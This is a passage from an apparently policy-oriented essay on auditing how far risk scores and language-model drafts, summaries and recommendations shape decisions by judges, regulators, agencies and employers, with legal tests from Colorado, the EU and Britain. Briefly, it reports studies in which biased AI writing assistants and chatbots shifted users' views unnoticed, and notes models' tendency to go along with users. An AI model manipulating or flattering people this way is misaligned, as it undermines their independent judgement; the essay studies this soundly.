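In Kentucky, the assessments appeared to have a large influence on judges in the first year and a modest one in 2016, so an auditor's conclusion would have depended on when they visited. Kentucky had no cases in which the assessment was randomly hidden from the judge, though, so other changes in the courts may explain part of the rise and part of the decline.

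Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by four percentage points, from 63 to 67 percent. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation. If the law caused the whole rise and no defendant was detained because of it, judges switched to following the recommendation in about 11 percent of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed with it.

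The economist Alex Albright used the Kentucky reform to study why a recommendation influences judges. The state already had risk scores before June 2011, when it added a recommendation not to set money bail for defendants below a cut-off score. Albright compared cases on either side of the cut-off, before and after the change. If recommendations matter only because judges learn about risk from them, this one should have had no effect, since judges could already learn that from the score. If they matter because they protect judges from blame, lenient decisions should have become more common below the cut-off.

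Albright's evidence favours the second explanation. Lenient recommendations give judges "cover", as the Albright slides put it. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that she followed the state's recommendation. This incentive resembles the one in the penalised office, but it can arise without an appraisal rule. A benefits officer may confirm a refusal she doubts because wrongly granting the benefit would be her mistake, whereas a wrong refusal would be partly the system's.

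Dane County's trial cannot separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the scores because it showed or hid them together. An auditor could add a third group, in which reviewers see the risk scores but no recommendation. If decisions change only when the recommendation is also shown, better training in how to read scores is unlikely to help.

Albright also found that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. A statewide override rate would hide this difference, as would a single average effect from a withholding trial. An auditor should decide which groups to compare before the trial begins, and make the trial large enough to compare them. Dane County's first year included 400 women, too few for the 2023 paper to offer more than suggestive evidence that the assessment made judges more lenient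 towards them.

### Hiding a language model's comments

An office can run a withholding trial on any output it can switch off. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Robert Korom and colleagues studied almost 40,000 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. A language model read clinicians' notes during visits and warned them of possible errors. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians received the warnings. Physicians who later reviewed a sample of the visits found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who received the warnings.

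Fewer errors are good for patients but do not show how much control clinicians kept. To measure control, an auditor would compare particular decisions with and without the warnings, such as how often clinicians prescribed an antibiotic, and check what clinicians did when a warning was wrong.

Language models also complicate the comparison. A risk score is a few numbers on a page, and a judge can do the same job without it. But if a model normally drafts the whole decision, an officer who doesn't see the draft has to write one herself. Her decision might change because she lost the recommendation or because she had to think about the file for half an hour. To separate these effects, an auditor could give some officers a neutral draft that sets out the facts and leaves the result blank.

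### What a withholding trial misses

The trial covers only cases that reach the reviewer. In Dane County, people arrested for lesser offences could pay a standard amount and leave before any hearing, so the trial provides no evidence about them. Utah's software could not score people with certain out-of-state records. In the benefits office, hiding recommendations from officers would provide no evidence about the 3,000 applications that the system closes before officers see them, which is the same agenda-setting problem as in New Haven. A trial also doesn't test who chose the formula. Dane County's officials decided which scores would lead to a bail recommendation, and that choice applied in both halves of the trial.

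A second difficulty is that the subtraction assumes a printout in one case does not affect decisions in others, but people talk and learn. Imai and colleagues checked for such effects and found evidence consistent with the assumption, though it may not hold everywhere. A judge who has seen hundreds of printouts can probably guess many of the hidden recommendations, especially when they depend on only nine facts. Suppose the true effect is 18 points, but reviewers guess the recommendation in half of the hidden cases and respond as if they had seen it. The measured effect would then be only 9 points.

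Colleagues can spread the effect further. In Dane County, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer also received the printout, so the trial measured its effect on the whole hearing, not just on the judge's thinking. If a lawyer learned from the printout which arguments worked and used them the next day in a case without one, the printout would have affected both groups of cases. An auditor can reduce this problem by hiding the output from whole offices for a period, but she would then be comparing perhaps 20 offices instead of 2,000 files, and chance differences between offices would matter much more.

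Habits formed before a trial are even harder to detect. Reviewers who have already absorbed a system's standards, as long-serving Polish counsellors may have, would decide the same way with the recommendation hidden, so the measured effect would be near zero. This kind of trial measures the effect of seeing one more recommendation, which can be much smaller than the effect of the whole system. One strength of the Dane County trial is that its judges had used the assessment for only about a month before randomisation began.

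Some uses of an output leave the decision unchanged. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, found that judges cited scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. An official's written reference to a score is therefore weak evidence that the score influenced her. If a judge would have set the same bail without the score, a withholding trial will correctly show no effect on her decision. The score may still make the decision harder for the defendant to challenge, because it appears on the record to rest on an objective measure.

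Finally, the evidence goes out of date once the trial ends. Dane County began printing the assessment for all eligible defendants on 3 January 2020, according to a county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019). The final results arrived four years later. Because no assessments were hidden from judges after 2019, this method can't show whether the judges later returned to their earlier habits, as Kentucky's did, or came to rely on the assessment more.

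An office could avoid this by never ending the trial. If the benefits office hid the recommendation in 5 percent of the files where the system recommends refusal, it would have 100 unaided decisions a year. That is enough to estimate the unaided refusal rate to within about 8 points, and so to detect the penalised office's 18-point effect. Officers would also get regular practice at deciding without help. The office would need time to decide those 100 files properly, and if it said it couldn't spare that time, the auditor would have reason to doubt that it decides the other 1,900 properly.

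## Government text drafted by language models

Researchers could measure the influence of Dane County's printout because judges made one main choice, between cash bail and a signature bond. Officials writing a regulation have many questions to settle, such as whom it covers, when it takes effect and what happens to people who miss a deadline. When they ask a language model for a first draft, they get a provisional answer to all of these.

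A draft influences officials differently from a score. It sets the order in which they consider the issues, its wording stands unless someone objects, and they have to think of any missing options themselves. A summary influences them earlier, because it determines which facts they know. The amount of editing is a poor measure of who decided, because an official can rewrite every sentence without changing any of the choices, or reverse a rule's effect by changing one word. This is a reason to question the exception for drafting tools in Colorado's 2026 rules on automated decisions.

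### The Transportation Department's plan

A US agency can take years to make a regulation. It usually publishes a proposed rule with a *preamble* that explains its reasons, then takes public comments, answers the significant ones and publishes a final rule.

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft its regulations with Gemini, Google's language model. The report drew on department records and interviews with six employees. The department had demonstrated the tool to more than 100 staff in December 2025, and one of them recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted rules to go from idea to complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. He said it shouldn't take more than 20 minutes to get a draft out of Gemini.

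An outsider can learn little about who would decide from the figure of 80 to 90 percent. The presenter reportedly called most of what goes into preambles "word salad". When the presenter typed in a topic from the audience, Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that the binding text was missing. A model could write nine tenths of the pages without writing any of the binding provisions. It would still have some influence, because courts judge a rule partly by the reasons the agency gave for it. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) quotes the law professor Bridget Dooling's warning that "if you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking".

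As for review, the presenter said staff would deal with the model's errors. One employee took this to mean that "our jobs would be to proofread this machine product". A proofreader looks for mistakes on the page, and would find nothing to correct in a sentence that exempts small airlines from an inspection if it is clear and cites the right statute.

A 20-minute draft leaves nearly all of the 30-day target for people to work on it, so the target alone is not evidence of rubber-stamping. But Zerzan told colleagues "We want good enough" and "We're flooding the zone", and the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers. Ascher argues that agencies should generate no more text than their staff have time to check. An earlier plan from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk ran, allowed 12 minutes for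 a person to review an AI-generated proposal to repeal a rule, according to Ascher and Lewis's *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*. At 250 words a minute, that is enough time to read 3,000 words once.

Little is publicly known about what the department did next. One employee told ProPublica that the department had used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was still unpublished, and there seems to be no list of later AI-drafted rules. Zerzan had called the department the first agency fully equipped to draft rules with AI, but two senior technology officials in the administration were sceptical, and one thought it was mostly marketing. The department did not respond to ProPublica's request for comment. In its AI policy, the Department of Transportation (2026) promises a public inventory of its AI uses and more oversight for uses with more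 impact. Such an inventory could list a drafting tool without identifying any clause that came from it.

The rules for disagreeing with a draft may matter as much as the draft itself. DOGE used a tool called SweetREX to review more than a thousand sections of the housing department's regulations. According to *FAR from the APA*, a critical commentary from the Center for Progressive Reform, staff had to justify in writing any disagreement with the tool's recommendations. Counsellors in Poland's job centres had to do the same when they changed a jobseeker's profile, and few changed one.

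### The Veterans Affairs contract list

In March 2025 the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans, was under orders to review all its contracts within 30 days. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at DOGE, wrote a program for the review on his second day. It used a language model to judge from the first 10,000 characters of each contract (about 2,500 words) whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the VA could cancel it. ProPublica obtained the code and found that the program flagged more than 2,000 contracts and valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000.

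ProPublica separately published an analysis of the prompts. The prompts included an instruction to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but no explanation of what a hospital needs to provide that care. The model flagged office internet services as too remote from patients. The program had extracted no details from another contract, and the model treated it as administrative support and flagged it. That contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely.

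Lavingia had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract. A model from late 2026 could read every contract in full and would probably not make the mistake about the lifts. But it would still apply the test that people wrote in the prompt. The only clarifications that responded to earlier errors dealt with the model flagging too few contracts. Lavingia thought a DOGE colleague had probably complained that a previous version was not aggressive enough. DOGE therefore had much of the influence that the model appears to have had.

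Accounts of what VA staff checked are incomplete. Lavingia says he handed them the list with the "munchable" contracts at the top, and that the VA cancelled nothing without human review. The VA says contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. Lavingia also says staff corrected the wrong dollar values, which would show that they checked the figures but not that they questioned the "munchable" label. Many people inside the VA told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. In a round of cuts before Lavingia's program existed, staff had to justify keeping a contract in no more than 255 characters, and one recalled having only a few hours to do it.

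The VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts. ProPublica found at least two dozen of them on Lavingia's list, including one to maintain a gene sequencer for cancer research. Chance could explain much of this overlap. The VA had about 76,000 contracts, so 600 picked at random would have included about 16 of the 2,000 on the list. The true overlap may be far larger, because the VA had not published a full list of cancellations. An auditor with that list could compare how often the VA cancelled flagged contracts and similar unflagged ones. In June 2025, two senators asked the VA's inspector general to investigate the cancellations.

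### Summaries and the facts that reach an official

Several US agencies are using or testing AI on public comments about proposed rules. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, analyses comments with a generative AI tool, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. Summaries could leave out important arguments before agencies used AI. Ascher and Lewis cite a federal appeals court ruling that officials who rely on "severely skewed" staff summaries may breach their duty to consider comments.

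Checking a summary against a random sample of comments can miss an important omission. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 comments, 12 of which point out that blind people cannot use the proposed online form, and the summary leaves this out. If an official reads 100 comments at random, the chance that she sees none of the 12 is about 28 percent (0.9 multiplied by itself 12 times). She could improve her chances by searching for comments from organisations that know the subject. Ascher suggests checking the summary against comments that the agency has independently judged to be important.

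In May 2025 the British government reported that, in a trial, a tool called Consult had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Officials reviewed the themes that the tool proposed and also analysed the responses themselves, and the results were nearly the same. This is good evidence that the tool found the common themes, but weaker evidence that it would catch an objection that only 12 people raise.

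### Tracing a rule choice by choice

Neither the Transportation Department nor the VA has published enough for an outsider to trace a decision from prompt to final text. A case from the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, is better documented. In 2023 the councillor Ramiro Rosário gave ChatGPT a 49-word prompt asking for a bill to stop the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. The Associated Press reported that he submitted the result unchanged, without telling the other 35 councillors where it came from, and that the council passed it unanimously. Rosário told reporters that the draft included ideas he had not thought of, such as a 30-day deadline for the city to replace a meter.

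Because the prompt is known, we can credit Rosário with the main policy and the model with the deadline. To see whether the deadline survived the council's own editing, we would also need the enacted text. An auditor could apply the same method to any rule or decision that a model helped to write:

1. Keep the prompts, the files that people gave the model, the model's name and version, every draft it produced and every later version, with dates and names.
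2. List the substantive choices. A choice is substantive if a different answer would change what someone must do, may do or receives.
3. For each choice, find the earliest document that contains it, and record who wrote that document.
4. Record each later change to the choice, who made it and what reason they gave.
5. Compare the final text with the first draft, choice by choice instead of word by word.

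For example, suppose the hypothetical benefits office wants a rule about late documents. The head of policy asks a language model for "a short rule that lets us close applications when documents are late" and attaches a neighbouring office's rule, which has a 14-day deadline. The model produces this draft:

> An applicant must supply any missing document within 14 days of the office's request. The office will send one reminder by email. If the document does not arrive in time, the office will close the application. An applicant who was ill may ask the office to reopen the application. An officer will decide whether to reopen it.

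A policy officer finds this stiff and rewrites it:

> Applicants have 14 days from the date of our request to send us whatever is missing. We will email them one reminder. We will close any application that is still incomplete after the 14 days. Anyone who missed the deadline through illness can ask us to reopen their case, and one of our officers will decide.

No three words in a row are the same in the two versions, yet the policy officer has changed none of the choices. The director then replaces "close" with "decide" in the third sentence, so that the office has to assess late applicants on the evidence it already holds. The trace looks like this:

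| Choice | First draft | Who introduced it | Final rule | Who changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long applicants have | 14 days | The neighbouring office | 14 days | Nobody |
| How the office reminds them | One email | The model | One email | Nobody |
| What happens if documents are late | The office closes the application | The head of policy | The office decides it | The director |
| What excuses lateness | Illness | The model | Illness | Nobody |
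| Who decides on reopening | An officer | The model | An officer | Nobody |

An auditor who had only the first draft and the final rule would credit the model with all five original choices. An auditor who also had the prompt and the attached file would credit it with three. Prompts are therefore important evidence, but agencies may not have to keep them. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies which create no records of their AI use in effect shield their decisions from oversight. The Transportation Department's policy follows the National Archives' retention schedules for AI records, but that would not preserve a prompt that does not count as a record.

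Prompts can also show that an official had more influence than the draft suggests. Ascher notes that language models tend to go along with what users want, and recommends that anyone reviewing a draft see the prompts behind it. A director who read only the model's draft might think closing applications was a neutral suggestion, when it was the head of policy's idea.

Counting the choices would be misleading because a count gives large and small choices the same weight, as Dahl's count of initiatives and vetoes does. The model introduced three of the five choices and all three survived, but the director's single word probably mattered more than the rest of the rule. If 3,000 applicants a year send documents late, that word affects all of them, whereas the illness clause might help 50. An auditor should therefore estimate how many people each choice affects.

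The table, like a trace of New Haven's decisions, omits options that never came up. For example, the missing documents may be mostly tax records, which the office itself could request from the tax authority. The auditor would have to look for these options in other sources, such as the old rule or complaints from people who advise applicants.

### Borrowing from research on copied laws

Political scientists and journalists have used software to find out who wrote American state laws. Interest groups publish *model bills*, ready-made texts for legislators to introduce. Matthew Burgess and colleagues built *The Legislative Influence Detector* (2016) to find text from these model bills in state bills. It uses a search engine to pick out likely matches, then compares each pair of texts using *local alignment*, a method biologists developed for comparing genes and proteins. This method finds the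 highest-scoring passages, adding points for matching words and subtracting points for words that differ or are missing. The detector found 14,137 cases in which a state bill shared text with a model bill. In 2019 *USA Today*, the *Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity reported that over eight years legislators had introduced more than 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model bills, and that more than 2,100 had become law.

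An auditor could use the same software to find first drafts that went into final rules almost unchanged. It works on thousands of documents, so she could quickly see which rules people seem to have edited least.

Matching words can't establish who made the choices, as the benefits rule shows. Suppose each matching word adds two points and each different or missing word subtracts one. The policy officer's version has 56 words, so it would score 112 against an identical copy. The director's version differs by one word and still scores 109, although that word changes what happens to 3,000 people. The best match between the model's draft and the policy officer's version scores below 10, although the choices are identical. Software that compares meanings would do better with the policy officer's rewrite, but it could easily miss the importance of the director's one-word change.

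Shared text can also have an innocent explanation. Two bills may both quote an older law, or a legislator may have wanted the policy anyway and used the model bill to save time. Researchers who study model bills have an advantage over auditors of AI drafts, because interest groups publish their texts, while an agency's first draft normally stays inside the agency.

### Whether a draft changes the official's mind

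An unchanged clause is ambiguous in the same way as an AI recommendation that nobody overrides. The director may have agreed that illness should be the only excuse, or may not have noticed that there was a choice to make. One way to find out is to have the director decide on the deadline, the excuses and so on without help, and write those decisions down, before reading the draft.

An auditor could also test a draft's influence by varying it. In a training exercise, the auditor could give 20 officials a draft with a 14-day deadline and another 20 the same draft with a 28-day deadline. If 17 officials in the first group end up with 14 days and only 2 in the second do, changing the draft has shifted the share who end up with 14 days by 75 percentage points. This is harder with a real regulation, because an agency writes each one only once, but it would suit routine letters and decisions.

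The auditor can also run the original prompt again, say 20 times. Ascher recommends asking a model the same question more than once because its answers vary. If illness is the only excuse in 19 of the 20 drafts, the office would probably have received that clause whichever draft it used. If the excuses vary widely, the office received the illness clause largely by chance.

Experiments suggest that some officials who keep a clause because they agree with it will have been persuaded by the draft. In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026), Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about subjects such as the death penalty. Some used an AI assistant whose suggestions for continuing their sentences favoured one side. Their views moved towards that side, and most did not notice the bias. Warning them about it, before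 or afterwards, did not reduce the effect. The suggestions also influenced participants more than similar points that they only read, so writing with the suggestions seems to matter.

Jillian Fisher and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to a government decision in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. Participants divided a city's spare money among public services, discussed the budget with a language model and could then revise it. When the researchers had given the model a liberal or conservative bias, budgets shifted in that direction, even among participants with the opposite politics.

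Summaries can have a similar effect. Abeer Alessa and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, showed 70 people either product reviews or summaries of them written by a language model that had not been told to promote anything. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product about 84 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for people who read the reviews.

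None of these participants was an official drafting a rule. Someone who has worked on aviation safety for twenty years would probably change their opinion less than a member of the public writing a short essay, though an official with 12 minutes might have less chance to form a view of her own. We can't learn from these experiments, or from the laboratory studies of reliance on AI, how often such persuasion happens in government.

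### Who keeps authority in newsrooms

News organisations face the same problem, because they too publish text that someone has to answer for. Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026), in *FAccT-Checked*, reviewed 209 works on AI and journalism. They divide editorial authority into three parts: the right to choose what gets published, recognition as someone whose knowledge counts, and responsibility for the result.

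This division is useful for government drafting because a model can affect one kind of authority without changing the others. Under the Transportation Department's plan, officials would still sign the rules and answer for them in court. But some of the department's rule writers have decades of experience, which they would have little occasion to use as proofreaders. They would lose mainly the second kind of authority, which does not appear on organisation charts.

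The review by Sorrentino and colleagues concludes that journalists gradually give up editorial judgement to language models, without any explicit policy. One reason is that a model can imitate the institution's voice, so a draft in the style of a newspaper or a ministry looks as if experienced colleagues have already checked it. This is a plausible explanation for light editing, but the review interprets existing studies and does not measure how often this happens. Sorrentino and colleagues acknowledge that another team might have organised the material differently.

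They also describe authority moving out of the newsroom to the companies that supply the models. In a government office, this could happen without anyone changing a rule or a prompt. Suppose the supplier updates its model, and the standard draft for late documents now gives applicants 10 days instead of 14. If officers usually keep the deadline in the draft, applicants lose four days without any official deciding that they should. An office could save its prompts, rerun them after each update, and compare the choices in the drafts.

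## Colorado's 2026 rules and the legal tests of human involvement

European data protection law gives people extra rights when a machine alone makes an important decision about them. Courts there have therefore had to determine how much a person must contribute before a decision no longer counts as automated. Colorado's lawmakers instead defined how much an AI output must contribute before their law applies. In November 2026 the state's attorney general adopted rules that make the company using the AI responsible for proving that the output did not matter.

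### SCHUFA and the score that decides

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It has exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. A company might try to avoid the article by having an employee approve each result, or by buying the automated part from someone else.

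The EU Court of Justice considered a case about credit scores that lenders buy from SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency explained its method only in general terms because it considered the details a trade secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

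On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also saw that the loan applicant would be less protected if only the refusal counted as the decision. She could then demand an explanation from the lender, which did not know how the credit agency SCHUFA had calculated the score, but not from SCHUFA.

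The ruling starts the inquiry at the agency rather than the bank, much as Domhoff's restudy of New Haven started with the architect's plan rather than the mayor's office. But the court did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score, and a high refusal rate is imperfect evidence of reliance. For example, a bank might refuse 970 of 1,000 applicants with poor scores. If its staff would have refused 950 of the same people after reading their payslips and existing debts, the score changed very few results. If they would have refused only 400, it changed more than half. The refusal rate is 97 percent in both cases. It is much better evidence of reliance when staff have little information besides the score.

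### Uber's two reviewers

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the role of employee approval in Uber's decisions to close the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal for alleged fraud. Uber said that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour, and that specialist staff in Kraków then investigated, with two of them having to agree before it removed a driver. A lower court had accepted this description in 2021.

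The appeal court held that Uber had not provided evidence that the staff's part was more than symbolic. Uber had not explained the reviewers' qualifications or knowledge, and there was no sign that a reviewer had talked to the drivers before closing their accounts.

Uber lost because a description of its procedure was not enough, and only Uber could have shown what the staff in Kraków did. Its loss does not establish that they rubber-stamped the software's flags, and they may have investigated each driver thoroughly.

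The rule that two people must agree may also be little stronger than requiring one approval if both reviewers see the same flag and the second can see that the first has already agreed. An auditor would want to know whether the reviewers ever disagreed, and whether each recorded a view before seeing the other's.

### Britain's new wording and Article 14

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced this part of it with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

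Article 22B restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. An organisation may now fully automate most other significant decisions if it provides the safeguards in Article 22C. It has to tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement. British organisations therefore have less reason than before to pretend that an employee makes the decision, although they could still avoid the safeguards if the pretence were believed.

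The UK's data protection regulator says in draft guidance on the new articles that spot checks are insufficient. This seems right if the question is who decided. If officers in the benefits office read 100 of the 2,000 recommended refusals and the rest went out automatically, no person took part in the other 1,900 decisions. The 100 checks could still be good evidence of whether the system's recommendations are correct.

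Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies earlier, when developers design a high-risk system. They must build it so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Requiring separate checks addresses the weakness in a rule like Uber's. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

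These articles concern what overseers are able to do, so an office could comply fully with Article 14 even if its officers never open a file. The duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### What Colorado's law covers

Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027 and concerns decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services.

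The law applies to a system only if companies use it to *materially influence* such a decision. To meet this test, the system's output must be a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision, meaning one large enough to matter. It must also affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying", or otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

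Lawyers could read the second part in two ways. On a strict reading, an output affects the outcome only if the outcome would have been different without it, which a withholding trial tests. On a looser reading, making a recommendation counts as affecting the outcome. Officers in the matched office would have refused almost all the same applicants without any recommendation, so the office would mostly fall outside the law on the strict reading but inside it on the looser one.

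A company has the following duties only if a system materially influenced a decision against someone. It has 30 days to explain in plain language what role the system played. The person can then have wrong data corrected and ask for a *meaningful human review*, which the company must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained for the task and have authority to change the decision. The reviewer must also consider the available relevant primary evidence, must not "default to the system output", and must have enough information to understand what the output is for and which factors produced it.

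The law would not cover several of the institutions discussed in earlier sections. Bail is not on the list of covered decisions. The main duties do not apply to organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, including health insurers, except when they act as employers, so the presumption described below would not apply to refusals like Cigna's. The law does list eligibility for public benefits, but it places its duties on a "person doing business in Colorado", and it may be unsettled whether that includes a state benefits office.

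### From two drafts to one rule

The legislature left it to the attorney general to clarify what "materially influence" means in practice. In August the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two possible standards and asked for comments.

| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| An output is too minor to count if | It had only a trifling, trivial or incidental impact | It was not a substantial factor, for example because other information played a significantly larger role |
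| Evidence that it had no material influence | The decision-maker recorded her own judgement first, never saw the output, decided against it, or applied a documented rule such as a minimum grade average | She independently analysed substantial other information that supported the outcome, and had the authority and knowledge to decide on it |

The two standards could lead to different results when a loan officer relies mostly on income and debts but uses a credit score to decide close cases. Standard 1 would cover the score because it has more than a trivial impact. Under Standard 2, the lender could argue that income and debts played a much larger role. The law-firm blog Byte Back (2026) concluded that companies would probably find Standard 2 easier to satisfy.

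Standard 1 also listed better evidence of who decided, including an unaided decision recorded before the output appeared. Standard 2 relied on the conditions that would have let someone decide for herself.

Both standards used the same presumption, which applied when three conditions were met: the output was about the person concerned, the decision-maker reviewed it or someone used it to screen what she saw, and it was "consistent with the outcome". Because it included screening, the presumption covered some agenda-setting, such as a filter that determines which job applications a manager gets to read.

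The department chose Standard 2 for its interim draft of 6 October and kept the condition that the output and the outcome agree. The attorney general adopted the final wording on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes its main provisions. Under Rule 6.2, an output about a person, such as a score or recommendation, is presumed to have materially influenced the decision if the company using the system looked at it before or while deciding.

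The August condition seems to have been dropped. It does not appear in the text Staney quotes, and in the rules' own hiring example the presumption applies because the manager saw the score, regardless of what she then decided. The rules now list a decision against the output as evidence a company can use to rebut the presumption, but that alone would prove little, since Standard 1 contained both the condition and this kind of rebuttal.

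Dropping the condition would make little practical difference to the benefits office. Under the August wording, the presumption covered the 1,960 refusals that officers confirmed. The November wording extends it to all 2,000, but the office can use its log to rebut the presumption for the 40 it reversed.

A company can now rebut the presumption with evidence that the person deciding:

- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output
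- had "the time reasonably necessary" to do so
- had the authority to conduct her own review
- had expertise in the subject
- decided against the output

Neither of the August lists included time. Its addition gives the attorney general a reason to ask for logs like those that showed how fast Cigna's doctors signed denials.

California's rules on automated decisions, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, treat similar evidence differently. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the rules cover a system only if a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who carefully studies both a score and a CV would take the system outside California's rules. In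 Colorado, her looking at the score would trigger the presumption, and the employer would then have to show that the CV mattered much more.

### A hiring manager and a score

In the example in Rule 6.3, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The score "is still presumed to have had a Material Influence", because the manager saw it while deciding. The employer can probably rebut this presumption, "so long as the hiring manager can provide evidence of the review". If the manager had hired the top name on a ranked list and looked at nothing else, the employer would have no evidence to rebut it. The law firm Fisher Phillips, which Staney quotes, concludes that "a human made the final call" is not a rebuttal by itself.

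The rule gives the right result in these two easy cases, but a third is harder. Suppose the manager interviews three candidates and rates Ana 7 out of 10, Ben 9 and Carla 5. The system scores Ana at 91 and Ben at 74. The manager would have hired Ben, but the gap between the system's scores worries her, so she hires Ana.

The score determined who got the job. Yet the employer has four of the five kinds of evidence, because it has interview notes, work samples and a manager with the time, authority and expertise to decide. The notes might reveal the score's effect if the manager wrote down her ratings before opening the scores and someone compared them with the result. A careful lawyer would say that the other information also had to play a significantly larger role than the score, and did not. But the manager is the person best placed to know that, and people are poor judges of why they changed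 their minds.

The employer could remove most of the doubt by having managers record a ranking before they see any scores. Such a ranking would presumably qualify as "other contemporaneous evidence", which the October draft accepted. But it would also show that the manager had switched from Ben to Ana, which gives employers a reason not to collect it, and the rule as Staney reports it lets them choose weaker evidence.

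### The three benefits offices under the rule

Assuming the law applied to the unread, matched and penalised offices, their rebuttal evidence would look like this:

| Evidence | Unread office | Matched office | Penalised office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent review of the file | No | Yes | Yes |
| Enough time | Perhaps, but unused | Yes | Yes |
| Authority to conduct a review | Yes | Yes | On paper |
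| Expertise | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decisions against the output | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| *Results that the recommendation settled or changed* | *1,960* | *Almost none* | *360* |

The rule distinguishes an office where officers approve the AI's recommendations without reading the files from one where they read the files and agree with the AI. The override rate could not do this because it measures only how often officers disagree, whereas the rule is based mainly on what they looked at.

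It would probably miss the penalised office. Its officers had time to read the files and did so, and the manual gives them authority, but they left 360 refusals that they thought were wrong in place because they feared for their appraisals. The attorney general could close this gap by counting authority only if a person can use it without being punished, and by asking for appraisal rules as well as manuals. Standard 2's August wording offered another way to detect the problem, because it required the outcome to be consistent with the other information that the officer reviewed. Anyone who read those 360 files might notice that the outcomes were inconsistent with that information.

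The 40 reversals should count only for the cases in which they happened. All three offices have 40, so the number does not prove that an office's officers are generally independent. Even in a single case, deciding against an output does not prove that the output had no influence. A judge in Dane County who saw that a bail recommendation was based on court dates missed long ago might have become more lenient as a result.

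The review that a rejected person can request follows stricter rules. According to Staney, the company has to confirm the request within 10 days and finish within 45, and AI "may not assist" the reviewer. This is the closest the law comes to an unaided decision, but the reviewer is supposed to have information about the original output, so she will usually know what the AI recommended. If companies published how often these reviews changed the result, the figure would have the same flaw as UnitedHealth's appeal figures, because the people who ask for a review are not typical of those who were refused.

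### Evidence written for the file

Colorado places the burden of proof on the party that holds the records, as the Amsterdam court in effect did with Uber. A rejected candidate cannot know whether the manager read her work samples, but the employer can ask the manager. Staney, who has spent 20 years in recruiting, writes that the industry tracked how fast recruiters made decisions but never how they made them, and doubts that many teams today could prove that a real review took place.

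The same party also writes the records. A benefits office worried about the rule could add a box to its screen with the words "I have independently reviewed the applicant's documents". Officers would tick it 2,000 times whether or not they had read the file, so the ticks wouldn't show which files they had read. Reasons drafted by a language model would look more convincing but have the same weakness.

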